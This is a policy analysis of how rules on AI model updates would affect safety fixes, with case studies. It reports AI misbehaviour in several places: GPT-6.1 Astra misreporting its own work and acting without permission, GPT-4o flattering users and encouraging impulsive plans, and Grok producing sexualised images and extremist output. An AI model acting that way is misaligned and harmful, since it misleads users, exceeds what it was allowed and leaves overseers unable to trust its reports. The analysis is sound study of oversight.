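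The exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but Afdideh and colleagues note that the EU has no equivalent procedure. When a provider assesses its own system, no authority agrees to the plan beforehand. Schnurr observes that describing future changes broadly gives a provider more freedom. However, a market regulator might later decide that an update fell outside the description, so a cautious provider could repeat the assessment anyway.

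A plan for changing one system may also not account for the effects on another vendor's system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores patients' surgical risk, and two others use that score to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set alarms on the ward. The first vendor retrains its system under a declared plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This slightly changes what the scores mean, so the ward alarm may perform worse even though its vendor hasn't changed it. Each vendor has followed the rules, and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

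### Rules that have not started

These high-risk duties don't apply yet, so none of them has delayed a fix by law. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment rewrote Article 43(3), on products, but left Article 43(4) unchanged.

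The amendment's preamble acknowledges that the compliance burden had become "heavier than expected" and attributes this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessors. It is referring to the burden of complying at all, not the burden of making changes.

The Act also has a grace period that could discourage repairs. A system already on the market when the rules start generally stays outside them until its design changes significantly. A vendor with an ageing product may therefore leave a fault unfixed if the repair needs a redesign, because the redesign would bring the whole product under the Act. How often this happens will depend on what counts as a significant design change. The maker of an old patient monitor faces a similar choice under the FDA's cybersecurity requirements.

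One new part of the Act pushes developers to make fixes. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material needs adequate safeguards and must "correct observed or reported misuse", including ways around the safeguards. A developer that learns of a new way around its image filter therefore has a legal reason to patch it quickly, and doesn't need approval first.

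### The code of practice for powerful models

The general-purpose models behind chatbots come under a separate part of the AI Act. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk.

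A company that signs the safety chapter keeps two main documents. The first is a framework describing how it assesses and limits risks across all its models. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and sends any update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The second is a report on each model, which the company must finish before release. The report explains why the company considers the model's remaining risk acceptable.

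The developer must update the model report when it has good reason to think that something has materially undermined this explanation. If an outside researcher finds a dangerous ability, or a serious incident occurs, the developer has a reasonable time to update the report. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, such as further training or access to new tools, the developer must finish both the update and a full risk assessment before it releases the change. The developer must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days, but doesn't need the office to approve it.

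The code works well for straightforward safety fixes. A stricter filter on questions about biological weapons strengthens the case that the risk is acceptable, so it shouldn't trigger an update before release. Only changes that could make the model more dangerous have to wait, and only until the developer finishes its own work. The developer judges which changes those are, although the Commission has been able since August 2026 to investigate and fine developers that break the underlying law.

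### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report.

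The law leaves it to these large developers to explain, in a published safety framework, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer that sets a high threshold will publish fewer reports, but outsiders can read the threshold and object to it. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

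SB 53 does not give the state power to approve or refuse a release. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but they can release a fix before reporting. The law therefore places little burden on a safety patch, unless the patch is large enough to count as a substantial modification and the report required for such a modification isn't ready.

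New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal law add regular risk reports and reviews by independent evaluators to what the two states require.

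### China's filing rules

China comes closest to requiring prior approval. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering a generative AI service to the public must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. In practice, regulators test a service before they accept the filing, so a chatbot company can't simply notify them and launch.

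The rules for later changes are lighter. A company must report changes to the filed details of its algorithm within ten working days of making them. An older rule from 2018 requires a security report before a company adds a function that could shape public opinion. The national standard on generative AI security calls for the company to carry out another assessment itself after an important update to a model. What counts as "important" is largely a matter of judgement, so a company with a borderline update may prefer to ask its local regulator and wait for permission.

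China's rules treat fixes for illegal content differently. A provider that discovers such content must promptly stop generating it, correct the problem by measures such as further training of the model, and then report to the authorities. Illegal content includes political speech that the government forbids, so this fast route serves censorship as well as safety.

### A wait before the next model

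Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a waiting period for using AI to improve AI, rather than for changing an existing model. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes this speed limit among its principles for American legislation. According to the passage quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the period. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will adopt a 14-day version voluntarily.

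As worded, the rule's waiting period need not delay a patch. It restricts one use of a new model inside the company, and customers could receive the model on the first day. A repaired version of an old model wouldn't normally have significantly greater capabilities, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. The developer could also use the new model immediately to search the old one for faults.

Whether a waiting period slows safety research depends on how lawmakers draft the rule. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes a wait before a company uses a new model for internal AI research and development, including safety research. Researchers would have to do without the new model for two months, even if it were much better than the old one at finding dangerous behaviour. A narrower rule that exempted safety research would avoid this delay but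 be harder to enforce, because an inspector would have to distinguish research that makes models safer from research that makes them more capable, and some projects do both.

Gould and Bostock estimated the effect on progress using a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than a single wait because the wait recurs with each new generation. Developers limit the delay by continuing their research with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, got similar results. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

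The two estimates come from the same forecasting project, so their agreement adds little confidence, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty. That calculation also generously assumed that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement. A law with that rule could also delay a repaired model, at least for use in research.

### Testing and licensing proposals

Other proposals would let the government intervene before a model reaches customers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (June 2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The November principles would let the government block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model if it posed an unacceptable risk. This is milder than the FDA's licensing of new drugs, because a fix can go ahead unless the government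 blocks it.

The distinction is weaker if mandatory tests must finish before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that requires the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if the agency missed its deadline, so the plan works much like the 30-day notice for changes to drugs. The institute objects that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity, since the agency would need enough staff and tools to evaluate every frontier release in time. It would need far more staff and tools if patches counted as releases.

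A deadline protects developers from an indefinite wait, but it may also encourage hurried reviews, as Carpenter's study of FDA deadlines suggested. AI reviewers would also have a harder task than the FDA's. Lifland supports a power to block models but expects unavoidable disputes over its use, because the science of assessing AI risk is immature. That immaturity means a low c in the break-even model, so strict licensing of every update would be difficult to defend today. But for a single release that could cause a catastrophe, B might be large enough to justify a wait even if reviewers miss most of the problems.

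Developers could also end up with many regulators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that federal law should mostly set a minimum, with states free to go further. That would cause little trouble while states require only reports. If several states required approval, a developer with one model for the whole country would have to wait for the slowest, as drug companies do. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even when they have followed the rules. This would still give them a reason to fix faults that no regulator has noticed.

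### When a fix is also an upgrade

Most of these rules work best if a developer can say whether a change is a repair or an improvement. That is usually possible for a filter outside the model. It is harder for retraining, which adjusts the same parameters that produce everything the model does. For example, a developer might retrain a chatbot to stop it helping users plan cyberattacks, and include new examples of secure programming in the training data. The new version would refuse more attackers, but it would also write better code, some of which could help an attacker who gets past the refusals.

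Under the EU code, the developer would have to check whether the new ability undermines its explanation of why the model is safe. If it does, the refusal training would have to wait with the rest of the update. In California, the same version might count as substantially modified and need a report. The developer could release the refusal training separately, but it would then have two versions to test, like a device maker that separates a security patch from a display correction. It could also add a temporary filter to the old model, which would be quicker but might block legitimate security work.

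Developers commonly reduce the risk of such updates by trying them on a small share of users first, but EU law leaves the status of these trials unclear. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Schnurr notes that high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, while general-purpose models don't appear to have one. If regulators treated every small trial as a full release, a developer would have to finish its paperwork before it could gather the evidence the paperwork requires.

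Companies that build products on another developer's model may have no control over when it changes. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, warn that when a developer retrains a general-purpose model, a medical product that uses it can behave differently even though neither the product's maker nor the hospital has changed anything. The developer's fix might reach the hospital overnight, while the company that sells the product is still legally responsible for showing that it works. That company can ask for a contract that gives it advance notice, or the right to stay on the old version while it runs its own tests, but patients remain exposed to the fault for as long as it stays on that version.

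## How deployed AI systems have been fixed, and what a waiting period would change

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users so much that the company withdrew it within a week. OpenAI didn't need a regulator's permission to release or withdraw it. A rule requiring 30 days of review would have delayed the faulty version's release, but might also have delayed its withdrawal.

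Developers can restore an earlier version of an AI system, change the instructions or filters around the model, or retrain the model itself. Retraining is usually much the slowest. OpenAI and Anthropic have documented several repairs well enough to date them:

| Fault | Release | First signs | Decision | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | 24–25 April 2025 | By 27 April | 27–28 April | New instructions on 27 April, old version restored about 29 April |
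| Claude Code thinks too little | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | 7 April | 7 April |
| Claude Code forgets its own reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Undated complaints | After more than a week of investigation | 10 April |
| Claude Code writes worse code | 16 April 2026 | Undated complaints | By 20 April | 20 April |
| GPT-6.1 Astra misleads users and oversteps | Never released | Tests before release | By 28 September 2026 | Successor published 17 November |

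### Why OpenAI missed the flattery

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The new version encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans, which OpenAI recognised could harm their mental health.

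Before OpenAI launched the update, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company trusted the users' reaction over the testers' unease, and later described the launch as "the wrong call".

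An outside reviewer who saw only the test results would probably have approved the update too. A reviewer who also read the testers' comments could have asked for a sycophancy test, which OpenAI was adding within days of the rollback. The outcome would therefore have depended more on what OpenAI had to disclose than on how long the review lasted. A larger trial might not have helped, because the trial users liked the faulty version.

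### Fixes that went wrong

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Users had complained that the tool sometimes thought so long that it seemed to freeze, so Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking. Next, to speed up sessions that had been idle for an hour, Anthropic tried to delete the model's old reasoning once. A bug deleted the reasoning again at every turn, so Claude kept working without its reasons for earlier choices. Anthropic then added an instruction to limit the length of a new model's long-winded answers, and the quality of its code fell.

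Wider tests and better tools would have helped more than extra time with both the length limit and the deletion bug. The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing, about as long as a 30-day review. Anthropic found the problem only when it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic's model Opus 4.7 later found the bug when given all the relevant code, though the previous version had missed it.

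These faults affected quality, and Anthropic reports no injuries from them, so they are better evidence of how often testing misses mistakes than of how much harm the mistakes do. A fault can also last for weeks even when it is easy to reverse. Anthropic took 34 days to restore the old thinking setting, partly because it struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

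A fix at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have failed at first. In January 2026 the company faced a backlash because its chatbot, Grok, was producing sexualised images of women and children. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that xAI limited image editing, then announced a wider block on 14 January. According to DW, the block was supposed to stop all users, including paying ones, from editing real people into revealing clothing. On 15 January The Washington Times (2026) wrote that multiple reports suggested the block wasn't working yet.

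A reviewer who spent an afternoon trying to get around the block would probably have found this. The reviewer could have found the original fault just as easily, by uploading a photograph and asking Grok to undress the person in it. The share of harmful changes that review catches (c in the break-even model) can be high even when the review is short, if reviewers look for the right thing.

Review can also fail because a company doesn't follow its own procedures. In May 2025, an employee bypassed xAI's code review and changed Grok's behaviour, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. The company promised new controls. Two months later, an update accidentally restored some discarded instructions, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X, according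 to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

### Retraining has side effects

New instructions are often a stopgap. In July 2025, Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the model's instructions and said it was still working on a fix to the model itself.

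The deeper fix is harder to predict, as OpenAI learned from a mostly harmless fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses that didn't use the personality. OpenAI noticed the increase in November 2025 but found the cause only after it had started training GPT-5.5, so that model picked up the habit too and needed an instruction to suppress it. A regulator could hardly have predicted any of this from a description of the Nerdy personality.

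A more serious side effect appeared in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026, a month after its *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the new model was less lazy than its predecessor, but that it wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and getting it to persist with difficult tasks.

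OpenAI cancelled the release and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks later. GPT-6.2 was a new flagship model, so seven weeks is only a rough guide to how long the repair took.

OpenAI's own review before release worked in this case. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. OpenAI's record supports this concern, since 17 months earlier it released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

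### What each rule would have changed

Suppose each developer applied for approval on the day its repair was ready, and the regulator approved it exactly 30 days later. Under a notify-and-proceed rule, assume the developer could act as soon as it had told the regulator.

| Repair | 30-day prior approval | Notify and proceed | Pre-agreed change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o rollback | Starts on 28 May instead of 28 April | No delay | No delay if the plan lists rollbacks |
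| Grok image block | Starts on 13 February instead of 14 January | No delay | Must pass the plan's tests first, which might reveal that it doesn't work |
| Claude Code corrections | Arrive on 7, 10 and 20 May instead of in April | No delay | No delay for restoring old settings, but the bug fix may fall outside the plan |
| GPT-6.2 | Arrives on 17 December | No delay | No delay if the plan covers retraining and the model passes |

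Requiring prior approval would have hindered the GPT-4o rollback most. OpenAI would have had to leave users with a version it knew was faulty or switch the model off. A law could avoid this by letting developers return to any version that regulators had already approved. But that exemption wouldn't have covered the emergency instructions OpenAI wrote on 27 April, because they were new.

Notify and proceed wouldn't have delayed any of the repairs, but it wouldn't have stopped any of the faulty releases. If OpenAI had followed a change plan that required each version to be at least as honest as the last, GPT-6.1 would have failed, but the flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed unless the plan had also included a test for flattery that OpenAI didn't yet use.

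### The assumption that decides the GPT-4o case

Under the break-even rule, review reduces harm when c·q·B > h·T. For GPT-4o, suppose the flattering version caused 1,000 seriously harmful conversations a day, an invented figure because nobody has measured this. That version was in use for about five days, so B = 5,000. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind in about a year and had to withdraw this one, so take q = 0.2. Suppose also that reviewers catch half of the bad updates, so c = 0.5.

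A review then prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 500 harmful conversations. Spread over a 30-day wait, that is about 17 a day, so the wait is worthwhile only if the problem the update fixes causes fewer than 17 harmful conversations a day.

Review was easily justified on safety grounds for the April update, which wasn't a response to a known danger, so h was close to zero. The rollback did respond to a known danger, with h = 1,000, and delaying it 30 days would have allowed another 30,000 harmful conversations. That is 60 times what the review could be expected to prevent, even if restoring the old version were as risky as releasing a new one.

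One bad update in five is very little data, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 72%. Across that range, the break-even point moves from about 0.4 to 60 harmful conversations a day, so the April update still passes and the rollback still fails. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but that number doesn't affect the answer either, because doubling it would double both the harm from waiting and the harm from a bad update.

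The answer depends on h, which is whether the change repairs something that is already hurting people. The value of c affects how much a review can achieve. If reviewers couldn't detect flattery at all, reviewing the April update would have been useless, though it would have done little harm to safety.

### When security fixes bring systems down

Quick fixes have done far more visible damage in computer security. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that more than eight million devices had crashed.

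CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis — Channel File 291* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between a new type of detection rule, which required 21 pieces of information, and Falcon, which supplied only 20. The mismatch had existed since February, but nobody noticed it because the earlier rules, including those in the tests, accepted anything as the 21st piece and so never checked it. When one of the July rules did check it, Falcon read past the end of its data and Windows crashed.

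Falcon had also passed Microsoft's certification tests with the detection files current at the time. But CrowdStrike sends new files between certifications to respond to attacks quickly, and it hadn't been releasing these files in stages. After the crash, it began sending each update to a small group of machines first and gave customers more control over when they received updates. If the first group had contained 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million.

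The CrowdStrike outage is better evidence for staged release than for a long wait. The mismatch went undetected through about five months of testing and use, and a detection rule that arrives 30 days late may miss the attack it was written for. The outage also shows the limits of rollback, because CrowdStrike withdrew the file in just over an hour but didn't report that about 99% of Falcon installations were back online until ten days later.

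AI is now finding security flaws faster, which puts more pressure on organisations to patch them. In a November Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that rushing to patch flaws can cause new faults. Their clearest example is a classified network at the US National Security Agency, which went offline on 17 November. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems hadn't restarted after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

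The other outages that month are weaker evidence. Microsoft traced its 11 November outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix, but it had started deploying that fix in the summer and said AI wasn't the cause. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked.

Delay is also risky. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a Google report on hackers who use AI to work backwards from a security patch to the flaw it closes. Publishing a patch therefore puts anyone who hasn't installed it in more danger, including customers who receive it later in a gradual release. The developer of an online chatbot can reduce this risk by changing the model on its own servers, which doesn't give attackers a copy of the fix.

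### One update for everyone, and copies that nobody can recall

AI companies can restore an old model within hours, without sending technicians to each machine as the A320 recall required. This makes a bad update less harmful, as long as somebody notices it. A rollback doesn't undo advice that a user has already followed, and it removes any good fixes that came with the bad update.

An AI company can also change its product for every user at once. OpenAI finished releasing the new GPT-4o a day after it began, so no users had the protection that slow approval gave patients in some countries in the Eprex case. Releasing an update to a few users at a time can restore that protection with few drawbacks, but only if the developer measures the right thing. Developers can detect a crash immediately, but they may mistake the effects of flattery for customer satisfaction.

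None of this applies to models that people can download and run on their own computers. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release of one to run more safety tests, because it couldn't take the model back once it was released, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. A developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or stop people from using the old one.

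That changes the GPT-4o calculation. If people kept using faulty copies for 1,000 days instead of five, B would rise from 5,000 to a million, and review would prevent an average of 100,000 harmful conversations. A 30-day wait would then be worthwhile unless the problem the release was meant to fix caused more than about 3,300 harmful conversations a day. Many users would move to newer models well before 1,000 days, but even 100 days of use would raise that threshold to about 330 a day, from 17 with five days of use.
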